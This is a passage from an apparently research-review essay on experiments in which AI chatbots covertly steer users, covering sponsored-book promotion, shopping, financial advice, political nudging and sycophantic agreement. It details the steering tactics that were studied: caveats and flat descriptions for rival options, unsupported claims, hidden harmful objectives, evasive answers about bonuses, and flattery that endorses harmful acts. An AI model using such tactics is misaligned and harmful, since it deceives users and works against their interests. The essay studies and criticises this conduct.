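Salvi and colleagues also studied how the chatbots steered people. They listed eleven tactics, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing, and had three language models look for them in every description. A tactic counted only if all three models found it. The results agreed well with two human readers' judgments on a sample of 75 descriptions, though less well on whether a description was too flat.

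The persuasive chatbot praised almost every sponsored book in glowing terms and almost none of the others. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to tie a sponsored book to the reader's tastes. It rarely made outright false claims. More often, it presented a plausible claim about critics or readers as fact, although nothing in the catalogue supported it.

The chatbot added caveats to unsponsored books, such as that some readers find the pace slow, or described them in a flat sentence like a library label. Caveats were 55 percentage points more common for unsponsored books than for sponsored ones, and flat descriptions were 42 points more common. On average, the chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

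Caveats and flat descriptions predicted people's choices better than praise did. In the statistical model, people were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and no sponsored ones than when it treated both alike. The equivalent differences were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 points for appeals to the reader's taste. Praise had no clear association with choices.

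Praise may still work, but nearly every conversation contained it, so there were few conversations without it for comparison. The chatbots also chose their tactics during the conversation, and a participant who already liked the sponsored book may have led the chatbot to say less about the others. Still, the pattern may explain why so few people noticed the steering. Shoppers know that sellers praise their goods, but a caveat about a rival book sounds like the candour they expect from an honest adviser, and a dull description gives them nothing to object to.

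When the chatbot had to hide its intent, it described the sponsored and unsponsored books more similarly. It appealed to the reader's taste half as often and almost stopped giving rival books flat descriptions. These and other changes in wording accounted for over 90% of the gap between its results and those of the less cautious chatbot. An operator who wants to avoid notice must therefore give up some influence, at least with these models and instructions. Users may thus limit steering a little even when few of them detect it, provided the operator worries about those few.

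### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for $1. The share who kept it ranged from 30% to 39% across the versions, and the differences could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people would have readily given up books they did not want. Participants in all versions were also about equally confident that their book suited them.

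A less flattering reading of the same figures is that many participants evidently cared little about the book they had picked, since about two thirds preferred a dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People with no strong preference are easy to steer and lose little as a result.

The researchers then revealed that the study was about persuasion, told participants which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three versions with a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1 point with the search page, where the change could be due to chance.

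The five-point change understates how readily people gave up their book, because most had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book after talking to the persuasive chatbot without labels, 26 (about one in six) switched to the dollar. Five people switched the other way. Most people stood by their choice, but a minority thought less of the book once they knew how they had come to choose it.

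The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, although they could already have learned which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues think these people learned only from the debriefing that the chatbot had been arguing for those books. The debriefing may also have pressured people somewhat to reject the book. That would help explain the drop with the neutral chatbot, which had not tried to persuade anyone.

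### How much the labels achieved

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such disclosures are necessary but far from sufficient. The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears from the percentages alone.

The unlabelled version ran from 19 to 26 January 2026 and the labelled one from 9 to 11 February, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February, which may have made the later participants more alert to advertising in chatbots. If so, the comparison would overstate the labels' effect. Other differences between the groups could have made it understate the effect.

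The study also had only enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller effect of the labels. After correction for multiple comparisons, the results are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall in sponsored choices to a 4-point rise. The study therefore doesn't rule out an effect, but it does suggest that labels leave most of the steering in place. The persuasive chatbot had raised sponsored choices by 34 points over the neutral one, so even a 15-point fall would have undone less than half of the increase.

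The sponsored books were also no worse than the others, so someone who saw the label and chose one because it was free and sounded appealing made no mistake. The chatbot gave more detail about the sponsored book's plot and characters, and even a reader who ignored the enthusiastic language might have chosen that book because they knew more about it. The experiment is strong evidence that chatbots can influence people without their noticing, but it is not evidence that the influence left them worse off.

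*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes the same experiment as *Ads that Talk Back*, the research paper mentioned earlier. The experiment makes it more plausible that people simply overlook labels. The researchers asked 179 people to do everyday tasks with a chatbot, without telling them that the study was about advertising. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used one that wove undisclosed ads into its answers, and others used one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. For example, a person who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get one that recommended a particular calorie-counting app.

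Half of the participants shown labelled ads said they had not noticed any advertising language. Tang and Shin asked about advertising rather than bias, so the wording of the question is less likely to explain these answers. But unlike Salvi and colleagues' participants, these people had no warning before they started.

The ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many participants said they preferred its answers and found them friendlier and more helpful. Some said they had completely handed over their decisions to it. Tang and Shin advise users to look for faint disclosure text, unfamiliar brands and sudden changes of tone. But users who look for unfamiliar brands would miss a large company that pays for promotion, and a chatbot that promotes a product smoothly need not change its tone. The bookshop experiment suggests that users might do better to watch how a chatbot talks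 about the alternatives, although they may find that just as hard to spot.

### When the favoured option is worse

Amit Zac and Michal Gal, in an article for ProMarket, report an experiment in which 265 people bought an item of clothing on Amazon. They had €15 to spend and could keep what was left, so choosing a more expensive item cost them money. Some used ordinary online search, some used ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and others used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products.

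People who used any of the chatbots spent more than those who searched on their own. The increase was largest with the steering version, at over €1 on average. The clothes bought with a chatbot's help had no better ratings from Amazon customers, though ratings are a rough measure of quality and a more expensive T-shirt may last longer.

According to Zac and Gal, users did not detect the manipulation, but they reported less trust in the chatbots than other participants had in search, and found the task harder. They still spent more, so low trust did not protect them, just as it did not protect the people in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's work on disclosure.

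Some of the extra spending came from how the chatbots select products in general. They favoured established brands, which often charge more, while Amazon's search tends to favour products that sell well. A user looking only for a paid promotion would miss this bias, because it occurs without a sponsor or a hidden instruction.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems about either money or emotions, each with one good option and three designed to be harmful. In the money problems, the harmful options included products that did not exist, cost more than the person needed to spend or would make them dependent on the seller. In the emotional problems, they were poor ways of coping, such as withdrawing or blaming oneself.

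Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated the options again. One assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden objective to move participants toward a harmful option, and a third had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

| Outcome | Helpful assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
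| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Money: called the assistant helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Money: mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotions: called the assistant helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
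| Emotions: mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper reports inconsistent rates of harmful switches on the money problems. The rates are 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden objective in its summary, but 28.3% and 61.4% in its results. The hidden objective therefore raised the rate by either 27 or 33 points, which is a large effect in both cases.

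The psychological tactics did not increase harmful switches, but more people mentioned an ulterior motive when the assistant used them on money problems. Each group had only about 40 people, so this difference is uncertain, but it fits the bookshop experiment, in which steering was harder to notice when the chatbot pushed less openly. A plain instruction worked about as well as the tactics, so a business would not need expertise in manipulation to steer people this way.

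The high helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, though Sabour and colleagues interpret them that way. Among people with money problems whose assistant had the tactics, 79% called it helpful and 29% mentioned an ulterior motive, so at least a few did both. The researchers never asked about motives directly, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

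Nobody lost money or harmed a relationship by following the advice, and people making real decisions might take more care. But the researchers excluded people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. Some of those people may be easier to manipulate, and they too use chatbots for advice.

### Eight weeks of political nudging

All of these chatbots steered people in a single session, on a decision that the researchers had set. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation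 in which it openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have such conversations.

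Other evidence suggests that strong experimental results may not carry over to politics in general. *The levers of political persuasion* and similar studies found that AI can change many people's minds in conversation, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no sign of this in real campaigns, although any campaign can use the technology. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side shifted people's views, while models that simply gave information had no detectable effect. That comparison is better evidence about a model's unintended slant than about covert steering, since nobody had told the informative models to persuade.

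The 1-point result is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including anyone who hardly ever discussed the policy with it, so it does not show that people were vigilant. If only one person in ten had a serious conversation about the policy, an effect of 0.34 standard deviations on those people, almost as large as that of the open conversation, would produce the same average. If everyone had discussed it often, the average would mean that covert argument was very weak. The average is the right figure for someone worried about elections in either case, but it leaves open whether people resist a steered answer once they get one.

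The 21-point shift also does not show that people were gullible. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who changes their mind after hearing good arguments from an open advocate may have judged the arguments and the advocate sensibly. The result does mean that a chatbot can have a large effect without hiding its aim.

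### Why books may be easier to steer than political views

The most obvious difference is that the political participants already had an opinion, and the chatbot argued against it. According to Sperber and colleagues, people check what they hear against what they already believe. Someone who supports a policy will have objections to an argument against it, but a reader who has never heard of a novel has no basis for disputing a remark about its slow pace. This can't be the whole explanation, because the open conversation moved the same kind of opinion by 21 points.

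The amount of argument also affects persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with debating champions, professional canvassers and other people in nearly 19,000 conversations, and found that the AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A chatbot that slips a political point into an answer about something else has little room for information. When the bookshop chatbots had to hide their intent, they also lost influence, and their descriptions of sponsored books were only 29 words longer than those of other books, instead of 67.

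Timing also made steering easier in the bookshop experiment. Customers had come to choose a book and did so within minutes, and everything the chatbot told them bore on that choice. Political participants may have read a covert argument weeks before giving their opinion, and could hear about the policy from the news, friends and family in the meantime. The bookshop's customers had no second source because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. Real shoppers can read reviews elsewhere, so the 61% figure may be too high for those who do.

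A small change in preference can determine which of several similar options a person chooses. A reader who likes five novels about equally needs only a slight push to pick one over the rest. The same push might shift a person's opinion about taxes a little without changing which side they are on.

The argument that a chatbot cannot force people into persuasive conversations is also weaker for shopping than for politics. Few people ask a chatbot to talk them out of their political views, but many ask it what to buy, often knowing little about the options. A test that covertly steered people's purchases over eight weeks, or their political views in a single conversation they started, would show how much of the difference comes from the subject and how much from the setting.

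## Experiments comparing AI and human advisors

The chatbots in the bookshop and novel experiments steered many people, but a human bookseller with the same sales target might have steered just as many. To learn whether people suspect an AI less than a person, researchers have to give both the same interest and let both argue for it. In the experiments closest to this, AI advisors influenced people's choices more than human advisors did, at least partly because they argued better. The evidence that people are also less suspicious of AI is mixed, and people sometimes trust a human expert more.

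### Two index funds, one strictly worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had 2,300 people act as investors in an online experiment. In each of six periods, the investors decided how much of a 100-unit income to put into a stock index. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

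An investor who pays in x units each period ends up with

(x − β) × (1 − α) × G

where β is the fee on each payment, α is the share that the fund takes at the end, and G is the growth of the index over the six periods. Both funds have the same G, so the market can't change which one is better. For someone who invests 100 units each period, the part of the formula that depends on the fund is

Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18

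Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

Fund B leaves this investor with about 2% more, whether the index rises or falls. For someone who invests 45 units, fund A leaves more, 39.13 against 37.83. The two funds leave the same amount when the investment is just under 67 units. This choice had a right answer that did not depend on the investor's tastes or attitude to risk, unlike the choice between two novels.

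At the index's average rate of growth, though, choosing the wrong fund would have cost the person investing 100 units only about 6p, and nobody could expect to lose more than about 9p. The participant who profited from the advice stood to earn £2.50. Investors therefore had little financial reason to check the advice, but this was equally true for every kind of advisor.

Some investors chose alone, and 63.7% of them picked the better fund. The others had to send at least one message to an advisor, who promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random. Some talked to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had no stated connection to anyone. Others used the same chatbot but read that their bank provided it. A third group talked to another participant with no special expertise, and a smaller fourth group talked to someone who worked as a financial advisor. Without instructions to promote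 either fund, the model identified the better one 99% of the time, so it did not recommend the worse one out of ignorance.

| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Total pull (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot, bonus disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
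| Lay human, bonus disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional human, bonus disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

The total pull is the difference between the two percentages. It would be zero if everyone ignored the advisor and 100 if everyone obeyed. The bank's chatbot had 23.5 points more pull than the lay human advisors, even though investors in both groups knew that someone would earn a bonus. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, its influence was useful, since only 10% of investors chose wrongly, compared with 36% of those without advice.

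### A bonus with no stated direction

Investors with a human advisor read that the advisor would receive a bonus whose size depended on which fund the investor chose. Investors with the bank's chatbot read that the bonus would go to another participant, who played the bank and never joined the conversation. The instructions did not include the size of the bonus or which fund would trigger it. If an investor asked the chatbot about the bonus, it was supposed to reply that it had no details.

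Greubel and colleagues expected the disclosure to make investors more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but the chatbot was about as influential as the neutral one, with a pull 2 points larger. The published standard errors imply that the disclosure is unlikely to have reduced the pull by more than about 7 points. This estimate is more precise than the bookshop experiment's comparison of chatbots with and without labels. As in the bookshop experiment, the researchers ran the versions on different days, but adjusting for differences in participants' backgrounds hardly changed the results.

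These investors had learned that the advisor had a motive but had to work out which fund it favoured. They could have guessed, since an advisor who keeps recommending one fund probably earns more from it. But the wording also fitted a bank that earned more when its customers chose well, and investors who understood it that way had no reason to discount the advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a vague disclosure does not protect people, but it did not test a specific one, such as a statement that the bank earns £2.50 if the investor chooses fund A.

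The chatbot influenced investors more than the human advisors did. Vagueness cannot explain the difference, because investors read equally vague wording about both. The motive behind the chatbot's advice may have been easier to overlook, since the human advisor personally stood to earn the bonus, while the participant who gained from the chatbot's advice was out of sight. The chatbot may also have argued better.

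### Professionals and knowledgeable investors

The fourth group's advisors were 200 people who said they worked as financial advisors, and the investors knew this. These advisors had a pull of 43.8 points, higher than the lay advisors but lower than the chatbots. Only about 100 investors heard them promote each fund, so the 10-point gap between them and the chatbots could be due to chance.

The professionals appeared to influence investors more than the lay advisors did, though this difference is uncertain. Investors had equal reason to suspect both groups, since both could earn the same bonus and investors read the same disclosure about each. If suspicion were the main limit on the lay advisors' influence, the professionals should have done no better. The difference suggests that skill or the authority of a job title matters more than suspicion.

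Bad advice misled knowledgeable investors too. Those who invested at least 67 units, and so should have chosen fund B, tended to score higher on a short financial literacy test. Without advice, 88% of them chose fund B. That share was 71% when a lay human promoted fund A and 48% when a chatbot did.

Many of these investors may have chosen correctly simply because Fund B had the lower percentage fee. Without advice, 72% of the people who should have avoided Fund B also chose it. Someone who only looks for the lower percentage may not know how to respond when a chatbot points out the higher charge on each payment.

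Higher scores on the literacy test predicted slightly more resistance. Among investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, each additional correct answer on the four-question test was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in the chance of choosing the better fund. The average score was 3.5 out of 4, so the test could not distinguish experts from people with a basic grasp of interest and inflation. About four in five investors with a chatbot used AI at least a few times a week, but Greubel and colleagues do not report testing whether frequent users were easier or harder to steer.

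### Better arguments or less suspicion

The transcripts rule out some simple explanations for the chatbots' greater success. Most investors sent only one message, whichever kind of advisor they had, so the chatbots did not succeed by keeping people talking. Chatbots and humans made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbots used fees as an argument in 91% of conversations and the human advisors in 81%. Human advisors were more likely to bring up irrelevant points, such as returns, which were the same for both funds. These differences did not account for the chatbots' greater success.

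Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9. They did not tell the model whether the advisor was human, and they instructed it to ignore how the investor reacted. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. In the conversations the researchers could score on every measure, the share of investors persuaded was 12 percentage points higher for chatbots than for humans. Allowing for the persuasiveness ratings reduced that gap to about 2 points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers also allowed for tone and other features of the language, the gap was about 6 points.

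The same model wrote the chatbots' advice and rated the conversations, so its ratings may have favoured its own style. Ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, but the two models may share biases that people do not have. An overall rating also doesn't distinguish a good argument from polished wording.

The experiment also lacked a human advisor without a disclosed bonus, so it can't show how much disclosure reduced their influence. If disclosure reduced the influence of human advisors but not of chatbots, that would be strong evidence that people are more suspicious of humans.

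Another way to separate the two explanations is to conceal who is giving the advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of their answers with an advisor. In one of the experiments, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the instructions called both "an advisor". Both argued for an answer the researchers assigned. Participants accepted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time.

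A belief that machines are neutral is unlikely to explain this gap unless participants guessed which advisors were machines. Some probably did, since long, orderly replies are easy to recognise as machine-written. The human advisors were also at a disadvantage because they had to argue against their own answer on 48% of trials. They had no financial stake in the outcome, so the experiment compares how persuasive the advisors were but doesn't show how people would have responded to an advisor with a known motive.

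Another experiment by Jones and colleagues tested how persuasive the AI label was without an argument. Some participants talked to an AI assistant about a question they had answered correctly and with great confidence, while others received only a one-line message from the assistant naming the answer it recommended. The assistant always recommended the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of participants in conversation, but only 17% with the one-line message.

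### Advisors who can only name a colour

Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) removed arguments from the comparison in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*. In their game, a pot is either blue or red, and three of its five balls match its colour. In each round, an advisor sees three draws from the pot and sends a one-word hint, "blue" or "red", to a guesser who earns more by naming the right colour. An unbiased advisor also earns more when the guesser is right. A biased advisor earns more when the guesser names one particular colour, whatever the pot's real colour. Guessers know how common biased advisors are but not whether theirs is one.

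A guesser with no other information should follow every hint. In the first round, for example, the majority of an unbiased advisor's three draws matches the pot 64.8% of the time. If half of all advisors are biased, equally often toward each colour, their hints are right half the time. A hint from an unknown advisor is then right with probability

0.5 × 0.648 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.574,

which is better than guessing. The researchers prove that following the hint remains the best choice in later rounds too. In practice, guessers followed human advisors who might be biased only about 75% of the time.

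Human advisors lost trust whether they stuck to their advice or changed it. The odds that a guesser would follow a hint fell by about 22% with each repetition of it, and by more than half when the advisor changed colour. When guessers knew that the advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the hint, but changing colour still did. Guessers who had seen more changes were more likely to believe afterwards that their advisor was unbiased. Guessers seem to have taken repetition as a sign of a hidden interest and change as a sign of ignorance. Kamijo and colleagues compare this to a financial advisor who seems to be paid to recommend a portfolio if it is the same every year, and seems incompetent if it is a new one.

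In other versions of the game, the advisor was a simple computer program. Guessers knew its rules, including its 10% error rate. They followed the programs about 6 percentage points more often than the human advisors, a difference that could be due to chance. Among biased advisors, the difference was larger, at about 15 points, and less likely to be due to chance. Each repetition by a program that might be biased lowered the odds of following it by only about 6%. A change of colour reduced trust in the program almost as much as in a human, so trust recovered only in part.

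The programs were biased exactly as often as the human advisors, and guessers knew this. Guessers still followed biased programs more than biased human advisors, and neither a real difference in motives nor better arguments can explain why. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people are less suspicious of a machine than of a person with the same interest.

The study is small, with about 20 guessers in each version. Games with a possibly biased program lasted 20 rounds, while those with a possibly biased human lasted 10. The human advisors also behaved more erratically because they relied too heavily on the latest three draws. A program with published rules is also very different from a chatbot whose instructions the user can't see.

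Being less suspicious helped the guessers in this game because following the hints was the best policy, but it could hurt people using a shopping assistant that keeps recommending the same brand. Repetition is one of the few signs of steering that an ordinary user can observe, and the guessers took less notice of it when the advisor was a machine.

### Whether people think AI is neutral

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls one possible explanation the *machine heuristic*, a rule of thumb that machines are accurate, objective and neutral, in the sense of having no personal motives.

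Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek (2023) found that people responded better to a disappointing price offer from an AI than to the same offer from a person, because they thought the AI had no selfish intentions. They responded better to a generous offer when it came from a person, because they did not think the AI had kind intentions either.

An AI can therefore seem both less selfish and less caring than a person. Oktar and colleagues treat these as separate judgments in their model. Someone who sees an AI as indifferent could, without contradiction, rate it as less benevolent than a human advisor and still see no reason to suspect a sales motive.

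*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which people judged AI systems for medical decisions to be objective and impartial, even when the systems reproduced biases from their training data. It also cites a finding that people think self-interest and bad intentions influence algorithms' decisions less than human ones. The paper suggests that chatbots strengthen the impression of impartiality with their encyclopaedic tone, frequent references to research and lack of any visible race, gender or class.

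Some users describe AI as neutral without being asked. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) quotes participants who praised a chatbot's advice as free from bias, including one who liked its "more objective standpoint". Such comments are a poor guide to how common this opinion is, since others may have held it without writing it down.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that directly tested whether people see less political bias in advice if it comes from an AI. The researchers showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for medical advice. Each participant read that the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. One conversation was about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, and the advice was either neutral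 or leaned toward conservative or liberal values. The researchers predicted before the study that participants would see less bias in advice from an AI, but the source made no significant difference.

This result counts against a general belief that AI is unbiased, but it is weak evidence about commercial motives. The question was about political bias, and the typical participant saw none in any version of the advice, so AI could hardly have seemed more neutral. The nurse also had nothing to sell. A fairer test would tell people that a drug company paid the nurse's employer or the AI's operator, and compare how much they discounted the same advice.

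### When people trust the human more

Landrum and colleagues' participants preferred the nurse in most other respects. On a five-point scale, they rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. They also thought the nurse was more competent and more benevolent. The benevolence scale measured whether participants thought the source was trustworthy, unbiased and likely to tell the whole story, which covers much of what a listener worried about a speaker's motives would want to know.

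Participants who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent, though neither relationship was strong. Still, people who suspect doctors of serving an institution may see an AI as a way to avoid that institution's influence, even when a hospital or company with its own interests runs the AI.

People can also prefer human experts for financial advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants trusted expert advice more than AI advice and were more willing to rely on it, though both differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also thought the AI advice was more likely to mislead someone who knew little about money. The AI, expert, and peer advice differed in style, so the ratings may partly reflect how the advice was written as well as what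 participants believed about its source.

AI advice also scored lower than expert advice for readability in that study. In the index-fund experiment, the human advisors' messages were slightly easier to read than the chatbots', according to a standard formula. Readability is therefore unlikely to explain why the chatbots had more influence.

An AI does not necessarily gain trust by being right, either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. Participants then trusted the advisor less, but their trust in the AI did not increase. They seem to have held the advisor responsible and treated the AI as a tool. If users think of a shopping assistant this way, they may judge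 only whether it works and not consider whose interests it serves.

Comparisons between AI and human advisors depend heavily on which humans the researchers choose. A licensed nurse has credentials and belongs to a profession with a good reputation, while most of the human advisors in the index-fund experiment were strangers from an online panel. Involving a human advisor can also make people more willing to follow an AI, as it did for customers receiving AI-generated investment advice in a field experiment that Greubel and colleagues cite. A bank whose customers distrust its chatbot could therefore have an employee pass on the same recommendation.

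### More trust and the same donations

Even when people trust an AI more, they may not act differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of advisor they had, and carried out the winner's decision with real money.

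| | ChatGPT | Human advisor | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of advisor (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Advisor agreed with and reassured the participant (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

Participants found ChatGPT more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors. They also found it more sycophantic, which is consistent with the transcripts, where ChatGPT endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and the human advisors did so in 47%. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as much as the human advisors and was more likely to give reasons for its suggestions.

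The differences in donations could all be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, such as ChatGPT lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice. But the large difference in trust between the two kinds of advisor clearly did not produce an equally large difference in donations.

This is probably because both advisors gave much the same advice. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged about £37 and the humans' about £36. But when the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it moved toward what the participant already had in mind. Neither advisor had a stake in the outcome or was told to argue for a particular amount, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone exploited participants' greater trust in ChatGPT to push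 donations up or down. In the index-fund experiment, where the advisors did push, the chatbots had the larger effect.

Participants were similarly unsuspicious of ChatGPT and the human advisors. When asked whether the advisor had tried to manipulate them, they gave both nearly the lowest possible rating, and the small difference could be due to chance. The comparison is less reliable because only 64% of those with a human advisor believed that they had talked to a human, even though the researchers had assured them of this. The ratings depended more on whether participants felt that the advisor had supported their original plan. Those who did were less likely to think that it had tried to manipulate them, whether it was ChatGPT or a human.

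## Experiments with assistants that flatter the user

A flattering chatbot agrees with whatever each user already thinks, whereas a sponsor's chatbot pushes every user toward the same product. Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel can therefore both come away believing that the AI took their side. This bias is hard to notice because it usually favors what the user already meant to do. In several experiments, flattery made people more certain that they were right, and many of them considered the flattering chatbot objective. But ordinary assistants, which flatter only moderately, also raise points that people had not considered, and in the broadest experiment so far, the effect of these new points outweighed that of the flattery.

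### What rewards an assistant for agreeing

Suppose a user is about to send her sister an angry message and asks a chatbot whether she is right. If the chatbot tells her that her anger is justified, she may rate it highly and use it again, even if she would be better off hearing that she may have misread her sister. The company that runs the chatbot is not harmed if the sisters stop speaking, so its incentives can differ from her interests.

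People often choose the agreeable chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

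The demand for flattery has limits, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering version, which participants found slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They also tested 54 other models from eight companies. All of these gave more arguments for the user's initial view than against it, but there was no clear trend toward more flattery after 2024. Companies may therefore profit from keeping some flattery but have little reason to add more.

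### Why agreement gets past the checks

Sperber and colleagues describe how people check a message partly by comparing it with what they already believe. A reply that agrees with the user therefore passes almost automatically. In a personal dispute, the chatbot also has only the user's side of the story, so its support is bound to fit the facts as the user sees them.

An assistant's wording can also make flattery harder to recognize. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked if he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called his actions unconventional but attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. It did not say that he was right, and its academic tone made its support sound like analysis.

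Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, suggest that flattery is harder to discount than most misinformation because it is about the user. A person who would check a surprising claim about a medicine has less reason to check a remark that they acted reasonably.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The best-known experiments on flattery come from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first tested 11 language models, which on average endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

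The models also endorsed harmful actions, such as forging a signature, in 47% of the replies that took an explicit position. The typical model took a position on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful action in ten. The tests date from 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

Cheng and colleagues then studied the effects on 2,405 Americans in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed that an AI or a person had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between participants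 who received support and those who received criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply from "AI" or "person" | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

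Willingness to repair the relationship included apologising and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Participants trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

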